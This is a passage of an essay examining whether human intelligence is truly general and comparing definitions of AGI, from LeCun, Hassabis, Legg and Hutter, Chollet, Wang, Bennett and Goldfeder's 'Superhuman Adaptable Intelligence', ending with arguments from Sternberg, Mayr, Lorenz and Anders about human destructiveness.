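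One example Yampolskiy takes from Chollet shows a similar bias in reasoning. People are much worse at finding the longest route through a set of points than the shortest, and on the longest-route problem they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

These examples show that humans without computers cannot do some learnable tasks. The conclusion that humans therefore lack general intelligence depends on Yampolskiy's very strict definition. Under that definition, if two agents could each learn one thing that the other couldn't, neither would be general. Yampolskiy accepts that this makes AGI the same as superintelligence, but most people use the term AGI to mean something less capable.

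### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun repeated his argument in December 2025 on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

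Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, meaning one that a computer program could in principle simulate. Hassabis made a weaker claim about humans. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that a general system's architecture could, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and Hassabis thinks that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. As for chess, he was more impressed that people had invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

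Goldfeder and colleagues answered him in their paper two months later. They deny confusing the two ideas and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that Hassabis's test is too easy. A home computer from the 1980s would pass it, because with enough memory and time it could run any program, including any learning program, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. A better test would measure how much a mind can learn with the resources it really has. But they judge humans by the share of all possible problems a human can handle, and no finite mind could do well on that measure. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is better evidence that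 human intelligence is general than his point about Turing machines, because it concerns what people with finite brains have done.

The two men disagreed less about AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, both said the large language models then available were not a path to human-level intelligence.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The claim about the "tiny sliver" draws on the no-free-lunch theorem. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, states the version that applies to learning. Every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counting equally.

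Suppose a learner has to predict a yes-or-no answer from two yes-or-no inputs. There are four possible input patterns, and a rule gives an answer for each, so there are 16 possible rules. The learner has seen the right answers for three patterns and has to guess the fourth. Two rules fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the fourth pattern. If all 16 rules are equally likely, any way of guessing will be right half the time.

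The same thing happens with more inputs. A learner can beat chance only by favouring some rules over others, and it then does worse than chance when a rule it disfavours is true. LeCun concludes in *Learning Abstractions* that "there can never be a completely general intelligence".

But the theorem gives every problem equal weight, even though some arise more often than others in the world. Chollet makes this point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, describing the universe, with its particular laws of physics, as a specialised environment. Most of the rules that the theorem covers have no pattern, so any description of one would be nearly as long as a complete list of its answers. Nobody could learn such a rule from examples, and it is hard to see why this should count against a mind. A mind suited to the regularities of this universe would be specialised compared with everything mathematically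 possible, but it might still be able to learn nearly everything that can be learned here.

LeCun suggests there may be regularities people can't detect. For example, the molecules in a gas might move in a highly structured way that people can't perceive, so they just call the motion heat. This is possible, but he offers no evidence for it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each. This argument would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common. Joint learning hurts performance when the tasks compete for the same capacity, so the effect of breadth depends on how much the tasks share.

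### Counting what a finite mind can represent

LeCun also argues from the number of possible functions. In the interview with Fridman, he treats the million fibres from one eye as a million yes-or-no inputs, and asks how many functions could sort the possible patterns into two groups. His answer is 2 to the power of a million, but that is the number of patterns. The number of functions is 2 raised to that number, so his slip understates his case. The brain can compute only a minute fraction of these functions, and he concludes that "we are ridiculously specialized".

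Forty yes-or-no inputs have 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.1 trillion. A function assigns yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion functions. A learner with a billion bits of memory has at most 2 to the power of a billion states, and it can't represent more functions than it has states. It can therefore represent at most one function in every 2 to the power of 1.0985 trillion, a number with about 331 billion digits. Doubling the memory would only reduce that to about 330 billion digits.

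This calculation applies to every finite machine. Given enough inputs, a mouse, a supercomputer and any future AI system would all have a share very close to zero. The count therefore refutes the idea that humans are universal, but it doesn't show that they are less general than other minds. Two minds can also differ hugely even when both their shares round to zero. For example, a learner with a billion bits of memory has 2 to the power of 999 million times as many possible states as one with a million bits.

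The number of functions a system can represent is also a poor measure of intelligence. A computer drive of about 137 gigabytes has 2⁴⁰ bits, enough to store a yes-or-no answer for every pattern of 40 binary inputs. It can represent every function of those inputs, so by this measure it is perfectly general for problems of that size. But if someone fills in the answers for half the patterns, the drive cannot be used to predict the rest. Good guesses about unseen cases require assumptions about which functions are likely, and LeCun counts those assumptions as specialisation.

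### "Human-level" as a comparison

Majumdar objects to the term "human-level intelligence", which he calls a "sociological comparison" that can't define AGI. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, so there is no single human level to compare a system with. Even if there were, he argues, matching it would not make a system general, because people are good at the tasks that their environment and culture have prepared them for.

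He proposes that anyone making a claim about AGI should specify a set of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, how to score the results and what resources the system may use. He then proves that the same system can count as AGI under one mix of tasks but not under another. Suppose a system succeeds at 95 per cent of written tasks and 5 per cent of physical ones. It will succeed at 86 per cent of tasks overall if nine in ten are written, but at only 14 per cent if nine in ten are physical.

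Majumdar's proof uses an extreme version of this. It takes an agent that does better at one task than another, and puts all the weight first on the stronger task and then on the weaker one. This works for any agent whose performance is uneven, so it is not a criticism of humans in particular. Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system. His theorem does not establish this, because it requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If a system may fail at 5 per cent of tasks, the theorem applies only when more than 5 per cent of the weight moves.

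Majumdar's framework also allows people to use human intelligence as a benchmark if they specify the tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues roughly do with their ten domains. Majumdar is right that there is no standard list of human tasks, but his own approach requires everyone to choose a list, including people who would prefer a definition that never mentions humans.

### Generality as a matter of degree

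In the passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet calls general intelligence "a spectrum" rather than something a system either has or lacks. LeCun seemed about to make a similar point in the interview with Fridman. He said that humans are "only slightly more general than", but Fridman interrupted before he could finish the comparison.

Human intelligence looks general when compared with other known minds. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes ants as intelligent in a sense, since they build complex tunnels and run a working colony, but identifies "general-purpose intelligence" as what distinguishes humans, because it lets them adapt to a diverse range of situations. Bats are far better at echolocation, but humans built sonar, and bats have built no comparable tool to make up for an ability they lack. None of the arguments from evolution, chess or mathematics gives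 a reason to think any other animal is more general than humans.

The objection is stronger when it concerns minds that don't exist yet. Humans may be the most general minds known, but more general ones may be possible. Tests made up of human tasks would underestimate a system that had many abilities outside those tasks. Developers who aimed only to match humans might also neglect useful tasks that nobody can do. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore deny that they are merely arguing about semantics. They think the name of a field's goal affects what people try to build, and would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which emphasises how fast a system learns useful tasks. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain, and told Manyika that his disagreement was with the word "general".

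If generality comes in degrees, we need a way to tell which of two minds is more general. The comparison is easy when one mind can do everything the other can and more, but Yampolskiy points out that humans can do things other animals can't, and vice versa. Counting tasks would not be enough, since chess could be one task or a thousand, depending on how finely someone divides it. Few people would hesitate to call a human more general than a mouse. It is harder to compare a human with an AI system that can estimate a person's age from a retinal image but can't remember yesterday's conversation. The answer depends on how much weight each ability gets, and studying humans can't determine that.

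## Definitions of intelligence that do not refer to humans

Mathematics might be able to determine how much each ability should count if studying humans can't. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to build a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They could not use IQ because it only compares a person with other people. Instead, they condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this phrase into a formula. The formula defines universal intelligence, which Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence.

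### Adding up rewards in every environment

The formula concerns an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins in each round, and the player wins a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and may change the guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test can fit this format.

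An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment that a computer program could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
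- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. This length is called Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 10-bit program. Their weights would be 1/8 (0.125) and 1/1024 (about 0.001). An agent that earns the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the second scores 0.125. An agent that earns half the reward in the first and all of it in the second scores 0.0625 plus 0.001, or about 0.063. The first agent scores about twice as high, although the second has the higher unweighted average reward.

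Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Anyone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will tend to score well if simple environments carry more weight. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to this measure, because the theorem assumes that every problem counts equally.

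*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. Preferring simple explanations is different from giving more weight to success in simple environments. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also doubts that simplicity is the best guide to prediction. He prefers the hypothesis that rules out the least while still meeting the requirements. He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, this choice improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing the simplest hypothesis. Binary arithmetic is a narrow test, but the result is a reason to doubt that simplicity is the only natural way to weight environments.

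The formula matches some common judgements about breadth. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns little reward outside chess, and chess has a small weight because it is complex. A basic program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score, but they suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine-learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses.

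Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can identify which of those run forever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a long enough calculation gets as close as desired to the true score, but there is no general way to know how close it is.

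Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, though anyone checking a sequence can look for only some of them. A practical test could use a sample of environments and a measure of complexity made computable by including a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already used such a measure for letter puzzles. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x combines two patterns, continues with g and has a complexity of 12. The test gave intuitively reasonable results when people took it. But Legg and Hutter think a good test should also require the test-taker to act, and the C-Test involves only finding patterns.

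Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. This is a good reason not to aim for a perfect score, but it doesn't justify rejecting the scale, since a runner's speed is worth measuring even though no runner could be infinitely fast.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. One machine might have a short built-in command for something that takes many lines of code on another. Anyone using Legg and Hutter's formula must therefore choose a reference machine, an idealised computer on which to measure the programs. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program's length. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines, and think that switching between simple machines would only slightly affect comparisons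 between highly intelligent agents.

But a few bits can change the agents' scores a great deal. In the example with two environments, a difference of 7 bits gives the simpler one 128 times as much weight as the other. If a different machine needs 10 bits for the first environment and 3 for the second, the first agent's score falls from 0.125 to about 0.001, and the second agent's rises from 0.063 to about 0.125. This puts the second agent far ahead, although neither agent has changed.

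Leike and Hutter, who had helped devise the original measure, proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the problem can be as bad as this example suggests. They studied a theoretical agent called AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers all the environments it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score only if it uses the same reference machine as the person scoring it.

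One of Leike and Hutter's machines gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain routine, but never gives it reward again once it departs from that routine. An AIXI that uses this machine follows the routine unless it already expects almost no reward, so it never finds out whether departing would really end its rewards. If the routine predicts only one binary digit in three correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter also proved that any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

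These machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to specify what would make a machine natural. One attempt to find a privileged machine, by studying how easily universal machines can simulate one another, failed because the mathematics has no solution of the required kind. Another idea is to accept only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Requiring a short program also gives little protection, because if the threatening machine's threshold for "almost no reward" is one-thousandth, it needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the original. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

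The formula therefore doesn't refer to humans, but someone still has to make a choice that affects the ranking. Even with a sensible machine, the weights have no particular connection to life on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth can do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Most people who buy a car don't care that its driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

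### Learning from limited experience

In Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent's built-in knowledge counts as much as what it learns. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that performance measured this way is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can program the answers in, as the engineers of Deep Blue largely did for chess, or supply huge amounts of practice. With enough data, a program that stores past situations and copies the action from the most similar one could master any video game while generalising very little.

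OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When the public got access to it, it took players below champion level only days to find ways to beat it reliably. The system could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. To measure it, an evaluator has to account for priors (what the system knows at the start), experience (how much it practises) and generalisation difficulty (how different the final test is from the practice). If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise unfamiliar tasks for the same amount of time, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, leave learning speed out of their definition of general intelligence.

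Chollet gives an example of generalisation difficulty. A system has to learn which points on a line are "true". During practice it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the test, which includes −0.1 as a true point. A longer program that stores the practice points and copies the answer from the nearest one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

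Chollet defines generalisation difficulty using two programs. The test program is the shortest one that does well enough on the test, and the practice program is the shortest one that performs best during practice. The difficulty is the fraction of the test program that remains to be written by someone who already has the practice program. If the test program is 100 bits long and that person needs 20 more bits to produce it, the difficulty is 0.2. If the practice program already does well enough on the test, the difficulty is zero. A stricter version also takes account of everything the developers built into the system, so that the system gets no credit for problems they solved in advance.

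This calculation also uses the shortest possible programs, so nobody can carry it out exactly, and its result depends on the reference machine. Bennett calls both measures "highly subjective" for this reason. Chollet, though, wants his definition to be useful for designing tests and doesn't present it as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

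Chollet's formulas don't mention humans, but they include a value for each task. The evaluator chooses these values, which Chollet says are subjective. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would give a high value to tasks that matter to humans and no value to tasks that don't.

Chollet considers a human frame of reference both legitimate and "necessary" for measuring intelligence. He holds that measurement requires a range of tasks, and that human-relevant tasks are the only range people can meaningfully assess at present. This position follows partly from his view that human intelligence is itself specialised, and it leads him to reject Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. He also wants to compare AI systems with humans, and uses "general AI" for a system whose generality is comparable to that of human intelligence.

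The comparison is fair only if both sides start with similar knowledge. Chollet would limit tests to what people seem to know from birth, such as that objects persist and that agents have goals, along with the basics of small numbers and geometry. Test questions couldn't use language, or even arrows, because people have to learn what those mean. Other primates seem to share much of this innate knowledge, so this part of his approach is less specific to humans than it sounds.

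### Adaptation and the artificial scientist

The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence without mentioning humans or any list of tasks. In a 1995 formulation that Legg and Hutter quote, he calls it the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that already knows everything relevant, or has unlimited time to work it out, doesn't need this ability. Wang's reasoning program NARS has to draw conclusions from incomplete and uncertain information and revise them as more arrives.

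AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it would be a poor example of intelligence on Wang's definition because its computing resources are unlimited. The two definitions also differ on a machine described by the philosopher Ned Block, which answers questions from an enormous look-up table. Legg and Hutter judge a system only by its results, so a table that worked in a wide range of environments would count as highly intelligent. Wang's definition could exclude it because a table that already contains every answer doesn't need to adapt.

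Legg and Hutter think the reference to limited resources is either unnecessary, if all real systems have limited resources, or mistaken. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. They argue that nobody would call the rat more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

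They are probably right about the rat, but the example only shows that using fewer resources doesn't make a system more intelligent. Wang could accept this and still hold that intelligence is what a system needs when its resources run short. A different weakness of his definition is that it describes what kind of ability intelligence is, but not how to compare two systems that adapt to different things.

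Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation. He objects to treating it as a property of software alone, because the same program may succeed or fail depending on its hardware and surroundings, including the person who judges whether it has succeeded. He therefore treats body, environment and goals as a single task. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the tasks the other can and more. This comparison covers both how much data a system needs to adapt and how much energy it uses.

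This comparison avoids weights altogether, but it doesn't rank humans against current AI systems, because each can do things the other can't.

Bennett sets the threshold for AGI at a system that adapts "at least as generally as a human scientist", which he calls an artificial scientist. It would have to decide which experiments are worth doing, plan and run them, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. He rejects the usual comparison with human performance on a broad range of tasks as "anthropocentric and hard to quantify". His own threshold has a better rationale, because science involves finding things out and not just repeating what people already know, but it also depends on humans.

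Useful experiments also require a view about what is worth knowing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes AI scientists as complementary to human scientists, who remain better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". A machine could adapt very well and still spend all its time counting grains of sand. Bennett might deny that this was science, but he would need some standard of importance to do so.

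### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition that describes an achievable goal, is consistent with its own terms, and lets people measure progress. They sort existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks include all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. They object to Chollet largely on grounds of consistency, because he uses "general" for an ability that he thinks is general only in a limited sense.

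Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't have to be good at all these tasks at once. They propose measuring how quickly a system acquires new skills rather than using a checklist, because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited.

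Under the definition, tasks outside the human range must have "utility", a condition Goldfeder and colleagues added to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks. They don't define the word. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions and leave the choice to others, calling it largely separate from their argument.

A measure of overall learning speed depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose one system can learn a new language in a day and boiler repair in a month, and another does the reverse. Nobody can say which learns faster overall without deciding how much each task matters. Boiler repair might count for more if tasks are weighted by economic value, but the language might count for more if people vote on the weights.

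Measuring learning speed also requires a level of performance at which a task counts as learned. The definition sets one only for tasks that people can do, where the system has to exceed human performance. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify whether to count hours, practice attempts or computing power. A system that its developers had already trained on boilers could pass a new boiler test almost immediately and so appear to learn quickly. Chollet's allowance for priors and experience would help correct for that earlier training.

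SAI's other weak point is that it still requires a system to exceed humans at human tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues warn that relying too much on "human-level" metrics could set the wrong target and confine tests to human concerns. They accept human performance only as a useful reference point early in development. Yet under their definition, a system that could quickly learn to cure diseases but could never learn to beat people at charades would fail. The narrower version in their abstract requires exceeding humans only at "anything important that we can do". This would probably exempt the system from charades, but it makes the lack of a definition of utility even more important.

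### Choosing the tasks

| Definition | What makes a system more intelligent | What determines which tasks count | Where humans come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | More expected reward across all computable environments | Program length on a chosen machine | Experts' definitions of human intelligence inspired the formula |
| Chollet | More skill from the same knowledge and practice | Values that the evaluator gives to tasks | Human-relevant tasks, innate human knowledge and the comparison for "general AI" |
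| Wang | Better adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources | The system's environment | Nowhere in the definition |
| Bennett | Completing every task another system can, and more | Body, environment and goals together | A human scientist is the threshold for AGI |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Faster learning of new tasks | "Utility", which has no definition | The system must be able to exceed humans at human tasks |

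Using these definitions to compare a person with an AI system requires deciding which tasks count. According to Majumdar, a definition that requires a system to solve any problem includes problems that no algorithm can solve, unless it restricts the problems, in which case the restriction "carries all the substantive content". Legg and Hutter avoid the first difficulty by requiring no particular level of success, but their weights have much the same effect as a restriction, because very complex environments hardly affect the score.

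In practice, human interests usually determine what counts as intelligence. Chollet doubts that people would recognise intelligence in a system whose abilities had no overlap with their own. He points out that people readily see intelligence in language and tool use, but not in an octopus's camouflage, which is also complex and highly adaptable.

Human judgement also affects how people assess Legg and Hutter's formula. Legg and Hutter support it partly by showing that it ranks simple agents in the order people would expect. If calculations showed that an ordinary adult scored below a program that merely keeps a table of past rewards, most people would probably conclude that the weights were wrong. They would be using humans as a clear case of general intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, even though the formula doesn't refer to humans.

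The best reply is that people can choose tasks for human purposes without using human performance as the standard. People want to know the shapes of proteins because this helps them understand diseases and develop drugs. But biologists judge AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting these shapes, by comparing its predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory, not with people's guesses.

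This reply weakens the objection from specialisation. People can value tasks that they can't do, such as estimating someone's age from an image of the retina, so a list of tasks chosen for human purposes can extend well beyond human abilities. Chollet's framework also allows for this, because an evaluator can give any task a value, and Chollet sees no reason to assume that human learning is the most efficient possible. The list would still omit tasks whose importance nobody had noticed, but it could grow as people discovered them.

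The reply doesn't provide a threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter's scale has no point at which general intelligence begins, and they didn't need one, because they were defining intelligence and not AGI. For a single task, the cut-off can depend on what the result is for. For example, a protein prediction might be good enough when a drug designer can safely skip a laboratory measurement. A definition of AGI would need a cut-off for every task on the list and a rule for how many tasks a system may fail. In Majumdar's framework, the user has to supply these numbers, while Chollet, Bennett, and Goldfeder and colleagues all fall back on a comparison with humans.

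## The argument from how humans use their abilities

Several definitions meant to avoid reference to humans still use them to set the threshold for AGI, so it matters whether humans are a good example to match. Critics who point to human destructiveness think humans are not a good example, but they draw three different conclusions from that destructiveness.

One conclusion is that human abilities fall short of intelligence:

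1. Intelligence is an ability that helps its possessor to survive.
2. Humans use their abilities in ways that endanger their own survival.
3. Human abilities are therefore a poor example of intelligence.

Another conclusion is about what to build:

1. Humans have far more power to destroy than restraint in using it.
2. A machine built to match humans would have the same power and no more restraint.
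3. Such a machine would therefore be dangerous, and humans are a bad model for it.

The most cautious conclusion is about evidence:

1. Showing that general intelligence is safe to have would take many intelligent species or a long record.
2. Humans are the only clear case, and they have been able to destroy themselves for only about 80 years.
3. Human survival so far is therefore weak evidence that general intelligence is safe.

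Someone could deny that intelligence has to help its possessor survive and still accept that 80 years is too short a record to show much.

### Intelligence as a means of survival

In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, the psychologist Robert Sternberg (2019) notes that almost every definition of intelligence mentions adapting to the environment. He asks how we should regard people who do well on intelligence tests but hasten their own extinction. His example is Krypton, Superman's home planet, whose people ignored a scientist's warning that it was about to explode. Sternberg thinks that letting themselves die was the opposite of adaptation, whatever their test scores.

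He proposes the term adaptive intelligence for intelligence judged by whether its use helps people and their species survive and thrive. He contrasts it with general intelligence as psychologists define it. In his view, humans have plenty of general intelligence but use much of it maladaptively. IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, while people changed the climate, built nuclear weapons and overused antibiotics until some stopped working. He cites an estimate that air pollution causes about 4.2 million deaths a year.

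These harms don't all support the claim that humans endanger their own survival. Air pollution on that scale kills roughly one person in 2,000 each year, which is terrible but doesn't threaten the species. On other measures, people are thriving. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) reports that life expectancy stayed between 20 and 30 years for most of the past 10,000 years and has since risen to 72. Before the Industrial Revolution, 19 people in 20 lived in extreme poverty, compared with about one in ten when he was writing. Nuclear weapons fit Sternberg's argument much better, because a large enough war could undo all of these gains.

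Survival alone would be a strange measure of intelligence, since cockroaches have existed for roughly 300 million years and Sternberg expects them to outlast humans. In Skeptic's *Why Should We Pursue Human Intelligence With AI?*, Rudy van Belkom likewise expects insects to survive a nuclear disaster and concludes that success depends on the environment. Sternberg broadens the meaning of adaptation to include changing the environment and finding a new one, as well as changing oneself to fit it. Cockroaches do little of the first two, and humans do more of both than any other species.

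This answer avoids classing cockroaches as highly intelligent, but it also weakens the case against humans. If reshaping the environment is a large part of adaptive intelligence, humans have a great deal of it, even though the results are sometimes disastrous. Sternberg doesn't explain how much danger would cancel out that ability.

He rejects several explanations of how intelligent people can act so destructively. One is that intelligence serves individuals and not the species. He replies that pollution also harms the people who cause it, and that evolutionary biologists scarcely pay attention to individuals. The second reply is doubtful because, in standard evolutionary theory, natural selection can spread a trait that helps individuals, or the genes they carry, even if it eventually ruins the species. An ability could therefore be an adaptation in the biologist's sense and still lead to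 extinction.

Another explanation is that intelligent life destroys itself once its technology is advanced enough, which some people think is why no aliens have visited Earth. Sternberg objects that intelligence is adaptive by definition, so a fatal set of skills can't be intelligence. This only settles what to call the skills. If every species with human-like abilities destroyed itself, anyone planning to build a machine with those abilities would still want to know.

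Sternberg had earlier tried adding wisdom to the analytical, creative and practical skills in his theory of "successful intelligence". He now considers this only a partial solution. Someone who invented a weapon that could end civilisation, made sure it worked and arranged its delivery would score so well on the other three that a very low score for wisdom might hardly matter. Hendrycks and colleagues' average has the same weakness, because high scores on some abilities can offset a very low score on another.

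Adaptive intelligence is also hard to measure. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* describes tests, based partly on Sternberg's theory, in which people think of hypotheses, design experiments, draw conclusions from data and review mock research reports. These skills are useful, but the inventor of the weapon would probably have them too. *Neuroenergetics and "General Intelligence"* accepts that culture defines successful adaptation, but still treats the usual test scores as an acceptable estimate of it in some cultures. A definition based on adaptation can also extend far beyond people. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* draws on Sternberg's work to discuss plant intelligence, and reports that Alfred Binet, who helped create the first intelligence test, considered even single-celled organisms intelligent.

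The biologist Ernst Mayr raised a related doubt about whether intelligence gives a species an advantage. In Mayr and Sagan (1996), *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, he argued that the search for radio signals from other civilisations had almost no chance of success. He estimated that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth, and that only one had developed enough intelligence to found a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, had evolved independently scores of times. This argument is milder than the claim, which some writers attribute to him, that intelligence is a lethal mutation.

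Mayr suggested two possible reasons why high intelligence is rare. Natural selection might not favour it at all, since millions of species get along without it, or it might be extraordinarily difficult to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy. The difficulty of acquiring an ability is not evidence against its value. Even if selection doesn't favour intelligence, that would mean most species don't need it, not that it is fatal to those that have it.

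Sagan, an astronomer, replied that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", other things being equal. His best example was asteroid impacts. He put the chance of one big enough to destroy civilisation at about one in 2,000 per century. At that rate, about five such asteroids would hit Earth in a million years, and only a species with advanced technology could see one coming and deflect it. The same kind of knowledge can protect a species from some dangers and expose it to others, so survival depends on the balance between them.

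### Why power might outrun restraint

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz offered an evolutionary explanation in *On Aggression* (1963). He thought that animals with dangerous natural weapons, such as wolves and ravens, had evolved strong inhibitions against killing their own kind. Early humans had no fangs or claws, so they had little need for them. Then they invented weapons, which improved much faster than new inhibitions could evolve. Long-range weapons made the problem worse because killers didn't have to see their victims suffer.

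Later research contradicts this picture of animals. Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021), in *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees on gorillas in the wild*, describe lethal violence within a species as relatively common among mammals. They also report two attacks in Gabon in which chimpanzees killed infant gorillas from groups they greatly outnumbered. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, compared five kinds of aggression in 100 primate species, including humans. They found that mild and lethal aggression had evolved largely separately, so how often members of a species squabble is a poor guide to how often they kill. This finding also counts against Lorenz's treatment of aggression as a single drive.

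Lorenz's point about weapons holds even if wolves are not gentle, because bombs still developed faster than human instincts could change. But if many animals lack reliable inhibitions against killing, then humans' lack of restraint is not unusual, and they differ from other animals mainly in the damage they can do when restraint fails.

The philosopher Günther Anders traced the problem to the limits of imagination. In a 1956 passage that Dawsey (2026) quotes, he wrote that people can make hydrogen bombs but cannot imagine what the bombs would do. They can kill hundreds of thousands but "cannot sufficiently mourn them or feel remorse". Anders called this the Promethean gap, after Prometheus, who gave humans fire in Greek myth. According to *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, he found similar gaps between doing and feeling, and between knowledge and conscience.

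Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* stresses that Anders wasn't accusing people of wickedness. The limits of human imagination are normal, and did no great harm while people could affect only what was near them. If he was right, a kind and conscientious engineer might help build something monstrous, because nobody can feel a million deaths a million times as strongly as one.

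But people can act on consequences they can't picture. Ord describes how researchers in the 1980s worked out that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and cause famine around the world. Nobody had to imagine billions starving to do the calculation or take it seriously. Anders identified a real weakness, but he didn't show that feeling is the only source of restraint.

Persson and Savulescu (2011) add in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that harming people is easier than benefiting them. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill several people today by driving into them. Hardly anyone gets the chance to save that many lives in a day, because a rescuer can only save people who are already in danger. Persson relies on the same comparison in *Unfit for the Future*.

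Persson and Savulescu trace the difference to the way complex things work. A person's life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them ends it. Saving someone's life secures only one of those conditions at one moment, so the rescuer can claim only part of the credit for the person's future, whereas a killer takes away all of it.

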